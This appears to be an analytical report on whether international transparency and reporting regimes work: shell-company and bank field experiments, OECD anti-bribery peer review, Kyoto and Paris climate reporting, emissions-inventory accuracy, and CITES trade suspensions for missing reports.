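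Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014), in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, describe the effects of money and risk in more than 3,500 emails to firms in 178 countries:

- Offering to pay a premium reduced compliance.
- Signs of corruption reduced replies, but also reduced compliance.
- Signs of terrorism, or a mention of the American tax authority, reduced offers of anonymous companies, but again reduced compliance.
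- Mentioning international law had no significant effect.

FATF wants firms to check risky clients more closely. The firms tested were somewhat more likely to avoid such clients, but did not ask them for better documents.

### Tax havens and rich countries

Allred and colleagues found that a country's FATF rating on company ownership explained less than 4 per cent of the variation in firms' compliance, and that its ratings on two related rules explained almost none. But assessors had given most countries one of the two lowest grades, so the ratings were unlikely to explain much.

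The type of country mattered more. Firms in tax havens asked for certified identification in response to 36.5 per cent of requests, compared with 13.3 per cent in OECD countries and 9.6 per cent in developing ones. According to the 2022 paper, a client had to approach more than 25 haven firms, on average, to find one that required no identification, compared with about ten in OECD countries and 12 in developing ones. American firms ignored 78 per cent of the emails. Of the 660 that replied, 274 offered a company without asking for identification and 62 asked for some form of it.

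The comparison between haven and American firms is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because the wording of the emails was randomized but the firms' locations were not. Haven firms deal with foreigners every day and have their forms ready, while many American firms serve only local clients. This difference might explain why haven firms answered more often, but it less easily explains why their answers were stricter.

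Outside pressure is a better explanation. Findley, Gullo and colleagues use a record of financial secrecy laws in 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015, which covers the laws as written but not their enforcement. In 2000, most large rich economies had stricter laws than the havens. By 2015 the havens had mostly overtaken them, after years of pressure from FATF, the United States and others. A small island that depends on foreign companies has a lot to lose from a blacklisting, whereas the United States has little reason to fear one, so the havens face a much larger L in the filing model.

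Pressure may have worked by making havens regulate incorporation firms. *Global Shell Games* reports that firms in several countries with such regulation nearly always asked for identification. The United States did not regulate incorporation firms.

Places with stricter laws in 2010 tended to have more compliant firms, but the laws accounted for only 17 per cent of the variation in compliance between places. Findley, Gullo and colleagues call this relationship "relatively strong", which seems to overstate it. If the 22 places named on their chart are the whole sample, chance would produce a link at least this strong about 6 per cent of the time. Firms in the United States complied far less than expected given the country's laws, and firms in Britain somewhat less.

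### The same test ten years later

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 emails. Since the first experiment, FATF had revised its standard, many governments had passed ownership laws, and Britain and the European Union had promoted public registers of owners.

| Result, as a share of all emails | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
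| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Ordinary copy required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification required | 8.7% | 10% |

An untraceable company had become slightly easier to get, taking about 10 emails instead of 11. The fall in full compliance is too large to be chance, but it may not mean that individual firms complied less, because the second search was more thorough and the industry had changed. For example, Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian firm at the centre of the Panama Papers leak, had closed. American firms made up nearly half of the first sample, so a different share of them in the second would move the averages even if no firm had changed its behaviour.

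The experiment could also have missed a real reform, because the emails tested what incorporation firms asked for, not what owners had to declare to the state in a public register. But the registers of the time did not check what people wrote. The British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. Britain began to require company directors and owners to verify their identity only in November 2025. The two rounds are not comparable enough to prove a decline, but they make it hard to believe that a decade of new rules had made incorporation firms much stricter.

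### Banks

A shell company is of limited use to a money launderer without a bank account. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in the conference draft *Behavioral Institutionalism*, therefore approached about 5,000 banks and about 7,000 intermediaries that help clients open accounts. Lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, so this time the researchers registered real companies and described them truthfully, but did not mention the study.

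The emails signalled risk mainly through the company's country of registration. The low-risk companies came from Australia and New Zealand, and the riskier ones from places including the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh. A trust and a planned company in Pakistan represented the risk of terrorist financing. Some emails also cited the rules or insisted on secrecy. The stated turnover was set at $500,000, $3 million or $30 million to test whether banks would relax their checks for a richer client.

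Before the experiment, the researchers asked 116 scholars to predict the results, and the scholars expected banks to respond strongly to risk. Most of the differences had little or no effect. The demand for secrecy and the link to Pakistan produced more refusals and more silence, but not more requests for identification. Turnover made no significant difference. The summary of the final article, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2024), concludes that banks "only marginally differentiated" between high-risk and low-risk customers, if at all.

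Their explanation is that banks follow fixed routines and pay little attention to the particular customer. This fits the banks' indifference to money, since a bank secretly willing to take risks for profit would have responded to it. But a bank that asked every new client for the owner's passport would also look insensitive to risk, and that would not be a failing. A first email is also little evidence of the checks a bank makes later. In earlier work, Sharman went through the process with 45 incorporation firms to the last step and found that none changed its requirements along the way, but banks have larger compliance departments and may behave differently.

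Banks replied to only 22.7 per cent of the 15,563 emails they were sent. Most of the silence probably does not reflect caution, because about three-quarters of the banks had also ignored a harmless test message. About a third of the replies that asked for identification did not say it had to be the owner's, so a criminal could satisfy the request by sending an assistant's passport.

### Bribes in Vietnam

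Peer review has a better record under the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, in force since 1999. Its members make it a crime at home for their companies to bribe officials abroad. They examine one another's enforcement records and publish the results, but a member that fails to prosecute keeps its seat. Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, studied whether this peer review changed companies' behavior.

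In Phase 1 of the reviews, reviewers checked whether each country's laws matched the convention. In Phase 2, from 2002, they checked whether the country was applying those laws properly. In Phase 3, which began in 2010, they looked at how governments had handled particular bribery cases, and no country could block its own report. They criticised Australia because only one of 28 referrals to its police had led to prosecutions. Members opened about 150 new investigations in the four years after Phase 3 began, up from 80 in the four years before.

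Jensen and Malesky used annual surveys of foreign companies in Vietnam. A company that fears prosecution at home may stop admitting to bribes while still paying them. Indeed, among companies from member countries, the share that skipped a direct question about bribery rose from 26 to 33 per cent after Phase 3 began.

To get round this, the survey used a *list experiment*. Half the companies, chosen at random, saw a list of three ordinary steps for getting registered, such as hiring a local law firm. The other half saw the same list plus a fourth step, paying an informal charge to speed things up. Each company reported only how many of the steps it had taken, so its answer did not normally reveal a bribe. Companies with the shorter list reported an average of 1.629 steps, and those with the longer list reported 1.882. The difference, 0.253, means that about 25 per cent of companies had paid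 a bribe.

Jensen and Malesky then compared companies that had registered before and after Phase 3 began. The share that bribed fell from 30 to about 22 per cent among companies from member countries and rose from 21 to nearly 27 per cent among those from non-members such as Taiwan and Singapore. After adjusting for industry, company size and similar factors, they estimate that Phase 3 reduced bribery by members' companies by 19.3 percentage points relative to non-members' companies.

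Most of that gap comes from non-members' companies, whose bribery rose by 14.4 points in the same model. Bribery by members' companies fell by only about 5 points. The full 19.3 points measures the effect of peer review only if bribery by members' companies would otherwise have risen as much as it did among non-members' companies. It might have, since Vietnam's entry into the World Trade Organization had given companies more reasons to bribe.

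Enforcement at home seems to have reduced bribery. Bribery fell by about 8 points among companies from members that had recently investigated or punished any foreign bribery, and hardly changed among companies from other members. Jensen and Malesky infer that companies' fear for their reputation kept them from bribing more, but that only enforcement made them bribe less. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result. In their preferred model, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance, though it is much larger in a model that compares companies from the same country.

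The list could also miss bribes paid through intermediaries. It treated hiring a local law or consulting firm as an ordinary step, although such firms sometimes pay the bribe and hide it in their bill. A company that switched from paying officials directly to paying through a consultant would look as if it had reformed, and Phase 3 gave companies a reason to switch. The results for government contracts do not settle the matter, because the survey could not show whether those bribes were paid before or after 2010.

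The convention may have caused the rise among non-members. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *"Leakage" in international regulatory regimes*, use a formal model to show how restraint by members' companies can lead outsiders to bribe more. According to the Duke Center for International Development's summary of this work, *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, the increase was large enough to cancel out the members' improvement. If the convention did cause the increase, the 19.3 points overstate how much members' companies improved.

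Whether total bribery rose or fell depends on the estimates used. Members' companies made up 59 per cent of foreign investors in Vietnam. If that share held throughout, the unadjusted survey averages imply that the share of all foreign companies that bribed fell from about 26 to 24 per cent, while the adjusted estimates imply that it rose by about 3 percentage points.

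## Climate reporting: suspension under Kyoto, no penalty under Paris

A bad review could cost a country money under the Kyoto Protocol, unlike under the anti-bribery convention. The protocol set binding limits on most developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. It let them trade emission units only if outside experts trusted their accounts. The Paris Agreement of 2015, which has largely replaced the protocol, extends the duty to report to nearly every country but has no penalty for a bad review.

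### What a country needed before it could trade

Each country with a Kyoto target received an allowance for the five years, called its *assigned amount*. A country that had emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year, usually 1990, and had promised an 8 per cent cut received 100 × 0.92 × 5 = 460 million units. Each unit covered one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. A country could sell its spare units. If it emitted more than its allowance, it had to buy more units, and it could also buy credits from projects that cut emissions abroad.

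Trading gave governments a reason to falsify their accounts. One that understated its emissions by a million tonnes would have a million more units to sell, and the buyers could use them to cover real emissions. In 2001 the parties therefore decided that a country's right to trade would depend on its reporting. A background paper from the secretariat of the UN climate convention, UNFCCC (2012), sets out the conditions. Apart from being a party to the protocol, the country mainly needed:

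- an agreed figure for its assigned amount;
- a *national system* for estimating emissions, meaning the offices, staff, laws and procedures behind the figures;
- a registry, or electronic account, to track its units;
- an annual inventory of its emissions.

Teams of experts from other countries reviewed the accounts every year and sometimes visited. If a country did not fix a serious problem during the review, the team raised a "question of implementation", which went to the *enforcement branch* of the protocol's Compliance Committee, a panel of legal experts from developed and developing countries. The branch heard the country's defence, published a preliminary finding, considered any further arguments and made a final decision. It could declare a country in breach, require a repair plan within three months and suspend the right to trade. It could not impose a fine, as UNFCCC's *The compliance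 procedure with respect to Bulgaria* (2011) explains.

### Greece, 2008

Greece was the first country to lose its right to trade emissions under Kyoto. An outside contractor had compiled its emissions inventory until the first half of 2007, when the environment ministry took over the technical work. By early 2008 the ministry had passed part of that work to a different contractor. The expert review coincided with the handover to the ministry. The reviewers could not meet the new staff or determine who was responsible for what and whether the old team had passed on its knowledge. The inventory due on 15 April 2007 arrived on 23 November.

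At a hearing in March 2008, Greece told the enforcement branch that its new system was working much better. It then filed its next inventory by the 15 April deadline. Two days later the branch suspended Greece anyway, by eight votes to one. UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2008) explains that filing on time "by itself does not demonstrate compliance". The branch wanted experts to visit Greece and examine an inventory that the new system had produced.

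The experts did so and reported that October that the system worked. They had questioned the staff at length and confirmed that the old contractor had handed over its data. UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008) lists the measures meant to keep the system working through future handovers. Ministry staff would stay involved throughout the new contractor's five-year term, deputies would cover for people who left, and the ministry would keep its own archive. On 13 November 2008, the branch restored Greece's right to trade.

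The suspension probably did Greece little harm. The European Union connected its members' registries to the UN's trading log only in October 2008, so for most of the 210 days Greece could not have traded much even without the suspension. The threat of a longer suspension, or the embarrassment of being the first country to face suspension, may have mattered more.

### Five more suspensions

Between 2009 and 2011, the branch suspended five more countries. The table includes Greece for comparison. Most of the dates come from the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2012).

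| Country | Main fault | Suspended | Reinstated | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | National system unreliable during handovers | 17 April 2008 | 13 November 2008 | 210 |
| Croatia | Claimed too large an allowance | 26 November 2009 | 8 February 2012 | 804 |
| Bulgaria | Weak institutions and too little expertise | 28 June 2010 | 4 February 2011 | 221 |
| Romania | Poor estimates and records, especially for forests and land use | 27 August 2011 | 13 July 2012 | 321 |
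| Ukraine | National system below the required standard | 12 October 2011 | 9 March 2012 | 149 |
| Lithuania | Poor estimates and records, especially for forests and land use | 21 December 2011 | 24 October 2012 | 308 |

Slovakia kept its right to trade. In August 2012 the branch found it in breach but decided that its national system was only partly impaired. The branch also replaced some of Slovakia's figures for refrigerants and similar industrial gases with the reviewers' own. The regime could therefore correct a doubtful figure without suspending the country that had filed it.

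Croatia's case was a legal dispute over the size of its allowance. The Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol* reports that Croatia added 3.5 million tonnes to its base-year emissions, relying on a decision by governments under the parent climate convention. Croatia's target was 95 per cent of base-year emissions over five years, so the addition would have given it about 16.6 million extra units (3.5 million × 0.95 × 5). Croatia appealed to the other parties and took two years to accept the reviewers' figure. The branch reinstated Croatia six weeks later.

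The other four had to rebuild an administrative system, and some of the changes looked fragile. In September 2010 Bulgaria adopted a regulation setting out who would compile its inventory and how. But UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2011) records the branch's concern that Bulgaria had recalculated many of its figures without giving written reasons and relied heavily on consultants with short contracts. The experts replied that the recalculations had made the inventory more reliable. Bulgaria promised to keep the same consultants for two more years and got its rights back, although it had not yet carried out all of its plan.

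Lithuania met more resistance when it asked for reinstatement in June 2012. The branch refused in July, then reinstated the country in October after reading a report by experts who had visited in late September. In every case, the branch relied on expert reviewers as well as the government's own account before it let a country with a faulty system trade again.

These governments had a financial reason to seek reinstatement quickly. Eastern Europe's heavy industry had collapsed after 1990, which left countries such as Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine with emissions far below their allowances and many units to sell. Novinite's *Bulgaria Back in Emissions Trade Game as It Regains Kyoto Accreditation* reports that Bulgaria's government expected the restored accreditation to bring in new revenue. The ban had also stopped Bulgarian companies from selling permits in the European Union's market. Bulgaria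 asked for reinstatement three days after the experts published a favourable report.

Suspension also cost little to run, though it was perhaps underfunded. The Compliance Committee's core budget for 2012 and 2013 was about €741,000. It had approval to seek another €418,000 in donations, but by July 2012 it had received only $44,000, all from Japan. The UN did not pay every member's travel costs, and the branch often had too few members present to make a decision. It then had to collect the missing votes electronically, including some of those that reinstated Ukraine and Lithuania.

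The suspensions made governments repair their emissions accounts, an effect that has not been shown for most of the regimes discussed so far. But they were not designed to reduce emissions. The secretariat noted that Bulgaria's fault was "not directly related" to whether it would meet its emissions target. A country with excellent accounts could emit any amount until 2012 without losing its right to trade emissions.

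### Canada's exit

Fixing its accounting cost Canada far less than meeting its emissions target would have. The enforcement branch took up Canada's case in 2008 because the country had no working registry. Canada set one up before the hearing, and the branch dropped the case. Canada had also promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but by 2011 it expected them to average 21 per cent above that level.

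Under Kyoto, a country that missed its target had 100 days after the final review to buy enough units. If it still fell short, it had to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next commitment period, and it could not sell units in the meantime. Canada's base-year emissions were about 594 million tonnes, so a gap of 27 percentage points over five years comes to roughly 800 million tonnes. With the extra 30 per cent, Canada would have had to make up about 1,040 million tonnes. Its environment minister estimated that buying enough units would cost $14 billion.

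Canada gave notice in December 2011 that it was leaving the Kyoto Protocol. Its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the commitment period ended. In February 2012, the compliance committee's "facilitative" branch, which offered help and early warnings, invited Canada to discuss the problem. Canada's chief negotiator replied that there was "little value" in talking because his country would no longer be a party when the committee came to assess compliance.

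The penalty was weak even for countries that stayed, because a government could avoid the extra 30 per cent by refusing a target for the next period. Japan and Russia refused one, though neither had missed its first target. Losing the right to trade could push a government to hire statisticians, but not to pay billions for emission units.

### Reports without penalties

The negotiators of the Paris Agreement wanted every large emitter to join, and they gave up enforcement to achieve this. Each country sets its own target, in a plan called a *nationally determined contribution*, and has no legal duty to achieve it. However, every two years it must file a *biennial transparency report*, with an emissions inventory and the information needed to track progress towards its target. Developed countries must also report the finance and technology they have provided to poorer ones.

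Experts from other countries then review the report. The country also answers questions from other governments in a public session, much as governments answer the torture committee. Least developed countries and small island states may file "at their discretion", so they have no fixed deadline.

A 12-member committee follows up on missing plans and reports. It must act in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way, so it can write letters, hold consultations, point a government towards funding and publish the fact that a report is missing. When a report exists but has serious and persistent faults, the committee may look into them only if the country agrees. Greece submitted its 2008 inventory on time, so under these rules it could have refused to let the committee examine the system behind it.

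The first reports were due by the end of 2024, and new climate plans by February 2025. In April 2025 the committee opened 208 cases. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025) shows that 171 of these concerned missing plans and 37 concerned missing reports or parts of them. The committee did not open cases against countries that had filed late but before its meeting. The backlog then shrank:

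| At the committee's meeting in | Parties without a new climate plan | Parties with mandatory reports missing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 171 | 37 |
| July 2025 | 163 | 33 |
| March 2026 | 55 | 15 |
| July 2026 | 45 | 14 |

By July 2026, 105 of the 119 countries with a fixed duty to report (88 per cent) had done so. According to UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026), 28 of the poorest and small-island states had also reported, although they did not have to. These figures give some support to the title of *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework* (Talley, Hedger, Simeonova and colleagues, 2026), at least on whether countries submit reports. Raustiala had found that environmental reporting rates were often under 50 per cent.

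The committee's effect is hard to judge. It sent letters and reminders throughout, and 75 plans arrived between October 2025 and March 2026. But the annual climate conference in Belém fell in the same period, and governments dislike arriving without a plan. Twelve governments had not answered any of the committee's notifications by July 2026. According to Changemakr's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026), the committee was going to invite them to its September meeting, where it hoped to find out what was stopping them.

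Shortages of money and staff explain many of the delays. In UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), more than 20 countries say they rely heavily on international consultants, and many depend on a small central team that loses its expertise when someone leaves. Donors tend to fund one report at a time, so the team may break up before the next is due. Greece and Bulgaria lost their trading rights because of much the same faults. Many governments also found that preparing the report improved coordination between ministries and helped them track their own targets, as Chayes and Chayes would have hoped.

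In July 2026, 18 months after the first reports were due, the committee was still discussing how to decide whether a report's faults were significant and persistent. By 17 November, countries had filed 140 first reports and experts had completed 112 reviews, so roughly 28 were still waiting for review six weeks before the second round was due on 31 December.

Those figures come from UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from COP31, the climate conference held in Antalya that month. The draft would have encouraged the remaining countries to send their first reports as soon as possible. The request was dropped when the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the whole text, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). The legal duty to report did not depend on the draft, so the December deadline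 still stands. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026), Stiell, who heads the secretariat, lists what the conference agreed, mainly on adaptation, finance and help for workers in declining industries. The list mentions no new consequence for failing to report.

### The United States and the price of wide membership

The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. Despite the Paris Agreement's soft rules, it left that agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. It is due to leave the parent climate convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). American governments have left the agreement over its goals and costs, not its reporting requirements, so the exits are weak evidence about the effect of reporting duties.

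The United States stopped reporting before it left the Paris Agreement. It did not send the annual inventory due in April 2025, although it still belonged to both the agreement and the UN climate convention, and it faced no penalty. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, obtained the finished inventory through a freedom of information request and published it. This was possible only because civil servants had already compiled the figures.

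In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme raised its forecast of warming by about 0.1°C and attributed the change to the American withdrawal (Naharnet, *US is a big reason for world losing ground*, 2026). The forecast assumes that countries keep their promises, so at least part of the increase probably comes from no longer counting the American promise rather than from new emissions.

The two treaties are too different for a fair test of whether penalties improve reporting. Kyoto's trading condition applied to fewer than 40 countries, nearly all of them European or rich, while the Paris duty covers 119 countries, many of which had rarely compiled an inventory. European governments must also report under EU law, and they already had systems built for Kyoto, so the earlier penalty may partly explain why they report on time under Paris.

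Under Kyoto, reporting an extra tonne of emissions could cost a country money. Missing a Paris target carries no financial penalty, so countries have less reason to hide their emissions and less reason to spend much on measuring them.

### Carbon trading brings a condition back

Article 6 of the Paris Agreement again lets countries trade emission cuts, and so restores part of the Kyoto condition. Suppose one country emits 100 million tonnes and another emits 200 million, and the first sells 10 million tonnes of its cuts to the second. The seller must then report 110 million and the buyer may report 190 million, which leaves the total at 300 million. Negotiators call this a *corresponding adjustment*. If the seller did not add the 10 million back, both countries would count the same cut and the total would seem to be 290 million.

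To trade emissions reductions under the Paris rules, a country must have a current climate plan, a system for authorising and tracking its trades, and the most recent emissions inventory the rules require of it. It records the adjustment for these trades in its biennial report. A poor country that wants to sell therefore has a commercial reason to file a report it could otherwise postpone.

Carbon Pulse's *Article 6 observers alarmed as missing BTRs delay corresponding adjustment* (June 2026) reported that dozens of governments were late with their first biennial transparency reports (BTRs), which worried carbon market participants because trading depends on these reports. Only about 15 of these governments had missed a binding deadline. Most of the rest must have been least developed countries or small island states, which may file when they choose. This discretion makes sense for a country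 with a two-person climate office, but it means that buyers of carbon credits have to wait for the selling country's report.

The Paris condition is weaker than Kyoto's in two respects. First, it affects only countries that want to trade, so a large emitter with no interest in selling cuts loses nothing by failing to meet it. Second, Paris has no enforcement branch. Experts review the trades and can publish any inconsistencies, but no panel can suspend a country from trading, as Kyoto's enforcement branch did with Greece. Buyers may put some pressure on sellers with poor accounts by refusing their units, though a buyer looking for cheap units has reason to overlook poor accounts.

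### Do the inventories match the air?

Expert reviewers check that a country has used an approved method, covered every source and done the arithmetic correctly. They don't measure emissions themselves, so a country can pass peer review with badly wrong figures.

An inventory usually multiplies an activity by an *emission factor*. A power station that burns a million tonnes of coal, at about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, emits 2.4 million tonnes. This works well for fossil fuels, because companies and tax offices record what people buy, but much less well for methane leaks. If a country has 1,000 gas wells and assumes that each leaks one tonne a year, it reports 1,000 tonnes. But if ten faulty wells leak 100 tonnes each, the real total is 1,990 tonnes.

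Scientists can check reported emissions by measuring the gas in the air from towers, aircraft or satellites, then using a model of the winds to estimate how much came from each region. This counts as verification, but it has its own errors because the winds are uncertain and the measurements cannot easily distinguish gas from a leaking pipe and gas from a nearby swamp.

The inventories are fairly good for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, as far as anyone can check. Checking is hard because plants absorb and release so much of the gas that the human share is difficult to isolate. In *Estimating US fossil fuel CO2 emissions from measurements of 14C in atmospheric CO2*, Basu and colleagues (2020) isolated the fossil share by measuring radioactive carbon-14, which fossil carbon is too old to contain. They estimated American emissions in 2010 at 1,653 million tonnes of carbon, which was higher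 than the official inventory but overlapped with the top of its margin of error.

Forest carbon is harder to assess. *Global Greenhouse Gas Reconciliation 2022* (Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared national inventories with 22 atmospheric models and found that land in Russia and Canada had recently absorbed more carbon than either government reported. Governments trying to look good would have overstated the absorption. The larger problem is that governments and most global climate models classify forest growth differently. Governments credit themselves with nearly all the carbon absorbed by forests they manage, including growth that would have happened anyway, while most of the models count much of that growth as natural. In 2018 Grassi and colleagues put the resulting gap at about 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly a tenth of the world's fossil emissions. Reports that follow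 the rules can therefore still give a misleading total.

The methane figures are the least accurate. In *National quantifications of methane emissions from fuel exploitation*, Shen and colleagues (2023) used 22 months of satellite data to estimate that the world's oil and gas industry emitted 30 per cent more methane than governments had reported, mainly because the figures from the United States, Russia, Venezuela and Turkmenistan were too low. Sherwin and colleagues (2024) examined nearly a million aerial measurements of American oil and gas sites, in six regions that produce about half the country's onshore oil and 29 per cent of its gas. The sites lost about 3 per cent of the gas produced, roughly three times the rate implied by the official inventory. Regional rates ranged from under 1 per cent to more than 9 per cent, so the average may not hold for the whole country.

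The American figures matter because the United States had one of the most detailed and carefully reviewed inventories in the world. Its officials published their methods and had no obvious wish to deceive. A strong national system of the kind Kyoto required protects against missing staff and lost files, but it cannot correct an emission factor that is too low. Atmospheric measurements can help correct such errors, and Britain and Switzerland already publish comparisons of these measurements with their inventories. The technique works even better for some ozone-depleting gases, which have almost no natural sources.

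### Whether reporting cuts emissions

No study seems to isolate the effect of national climate reports on national emissions. The closest evidence concerns the Kyoto Protocol as a whole. In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that took part fully met their targets, nine of them by using units or credits from abroad. Together they beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but 2.2 billion of that was "hot air", the surplus left by the collapse of communist industry. As Downs and his co-authors would argue, compliance was excellent because most of the targets were easy to meet.

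Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, compared countries with and without Kyoto targets and estimated that a target reduced domestic emissions by about 7 per cent. It did not reduce emissions from consumption, because countries with targets imported more carbon-intensive goods. The 7 per cent reduction cannot be credited to reporting, since the same countries also had targets, carbon markets and new domestic policies.

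The United States began requiring large industrial sites to report their emissions in 2010, and then published the figures. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that sites cut their emissions by 7.9 per cent after publication, apparently because managers could see how they compared with their rivals. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) found a similar fall of 7 per cent in the emission rates of American power plants that had to report. But companies that also owned plants outside the programme shifted some of their emissions to those plants, which offset part of the gain.

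These companies faced legal penalties for not reporting and had close competitors to measure themselves against. A government has neither under the Paris Agreement. Changing a country's energy supply is also much harder than tuning a boiler. Governments and companies often fail to respond even to direct evidence of a leak. The UN's methane observatory alerts them when satellites detect a large plume, and in 2025 it reported that they had responded to about 12 per cent of its alerts, up from 1 per cent a year earlier.

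## Wildlife, ozone and trade treaties: penalties for missing reports

A country that misses a report under CITES, the endangered-species convention, can lose its legal trade in goods ranging from orchids to crocodile skins, whereas under the Paris Agreement it gets a reminder. CITES has 185 parties and covers more than 40,900 species. The Congressional Research Service's *The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species* explains that the treaty bans most commercial trade in species threatened with extinction and controls trade in others to prevent their decline.

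### Three years without a report

Each party to CITES must report its wildlife trade by 31 October of the following year. If it misses three reports in a row without a good reason, the Standing Committee, a group of governments that oversees the treaty between conferences, can recommend that the other parties stop trading with it. The party usually gets 60 days' warning. The suspension covers all trade in listed species, including non-commercial shipments such as scientific samples (CITES, 2016).

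These suspensions are not legally binding. John Scanlon, a former head of the CITES secretariat, wrote in 2024 that nothing in the convention obliges governments to apply them. He also wrote that the parties use the compliance process inconsistently but take it seriously, partly because of the threat of sanctions. At least one large importer, the United States, applies the suspensions. Its Fish and Wildlife Service lifted a ban on Liberian wildlife, then restored it in February 2005 because Liberia had not shown progress on a wildlife law.

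CITES also asks for a second report, on laws and enforcement, but has no procedure for punishing parties that fail to send it. In 2014 the secretariat complained that "a large number" of these reports were missing more than eight months after the deadline. Only about ten parties had gone three years without submitting an annual trade report. The comparison is rough, because the first figure counts one missed deadline and the second counts three, but both cover the same governments and the same treaty.

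### The round of December 2002

In November 2002 the committee decided that several parties had failed to report for three years. Cambodia submitted its reports for 1997 to 2000 during the conference in Santiago that month. On 19 December the secretariat listed eight others: Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Djibouti, Dominica, Liberia, Rwanda, Somalia and Vanuatu.

According to CITES's *National reports* (2003), the secretariat had listed Bangladesh by mistake, and withdrew the suspension with an apology seven weeks later. Dominica sent copies of some permits on the day the list came out. Vanuatu entered its trade records into a computer and filed five years of reports. By the following April, the secretariat was preparing to lift the suspensions of Dominica and Vanuatu, but had heard nothing from the other five countries.

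Several of the countries that had not reported were at war or recovering from war, and Somalia had no functioning national government. Chayes and Chayes would expect a penalty to achieve little in such countries, because a government without a wildlife office cannot compile a report, even to avoid a suspension.

### Who files after a threat

Most parties file once the committee threatens them with suspension. In March 2013 it gave 14 parties another 60 days to file. According to CITES's *Late submission or non-submission of national reports* (2014), nine met the deadline and two more filed within the next five days, before the secretariat announced any suspensions. Four later rounds had similar results.

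| Threatened in | Parties | Filed before suspension | Suspended, with time until lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 14 | 11 | Djibouti (115 days), Lesotho (lifted by October 2018), Afghanistan (not lifted) |
| November 2017 | 5 | 2 | Saint Vincent and the Grenadines (9 days), Dominica (107 days), Djibouti (not lifted) |
| October 2018 | 9 | 6 | Solomon Islands (4 days), Iceland (12 days), Saint Kitts and Nevis (12 days) |
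| March 2022 | 11 | 8 | Chad (21 days), Libya (15 months), Sao Tome and Principe (34 months) |
| November 2023 | 11 | 8 | Saint Vincent and the Grenadines (same day), Brunei (46 days), Somalia (lifted by November 2025) |

In these five rounds, the committee threatened parties with suspension 50 times. In 35 cases, the party filed before it was suspended. The other 15 cases led to suspensions, at least nine of which ended within four months.

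Some of these reports would have arrived anyway. In early 2003, 89 per cent of parties had reported for 1999, 79 per cent for 2000 and 59 per cent for 2001, which suggests that many governments file late. But CITES's *National reports* (2022) shows that the Solomon Islands, which had sent nothing for three years, filed within four days of losing its trade. A general habit of lateness does not explain that timing. The speed also suggests that the report was not hard to produce.

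Poverty does not fully explain the missing reports either. Iceland has gone through the procedure twice. Before the March 2022 meeting, the secretariat listed 21 parties, including Australia, as having missed three years of reports. Ten of them, including Australia, were no longer on the list when the committee issued its threats.

The effect of penalties on each country may not last. CITES's *Soumission des rapports annuels* (2018) asked the committee to congratulate the parties because, for the first time, none had failed to report for three consecutive years. However, the third year's report was not yet due, and 13 parties had missed the first two. The committee threatened nine of the 13 with trade suspensions at that meeting, and three had their trade in CITES-listed species suspended the following January.

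Djibouti shows how a penalty can work once and then fail. It filed its missing reports in August 2013, three months after its trade was suspended, and the secretariat lifted the suspension that September. Djibouti then stopped reporting again. The committee's next suspension took effect in January 2018 and remains in force.

By then the country had little to gain from filing. Since 2004 a separate suspension has blocked its commercial wildlife trade because it lacks an adequate law, so new reports would restore only non-commercial trade. Sao Tome and Principe was in the same position when it finally filed, according to CITES's *Withdrawal of recommendation to suspend trade for non-submission of annual reports* (2025). Overlapping penalties can weaken each other, because a country that fixes one problem may still be unable to resume its trade.

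In November 2025, only Afghanistan, Djibouti and Grenada were still suspended for missing annual reports, according to a copy of the suspension list kept by METI, the Japanese trade ministry. IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations, reported at the time that Grenada was one of 14 parties the committee threatened in January 2016. Although Grenada is not at war and has a government, a separate suspension has also blocked its exports of queen conch, a large edible sea snail, since May 2016.

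No parties were on the November list after the round that began in February 2025. CITES's *Submission of annual reports* (2025) named seven parties that were three years behind. Three had filed by the meeting, and New Zealand, speaking for Samoa, said staff changes had delayed Samoa's reports. The Standing Committee met again from 2 to 6 November 2026 (Geneva Environment Network's *81st Meeting of the CITES Standing Committee*), so the list may have changed since.

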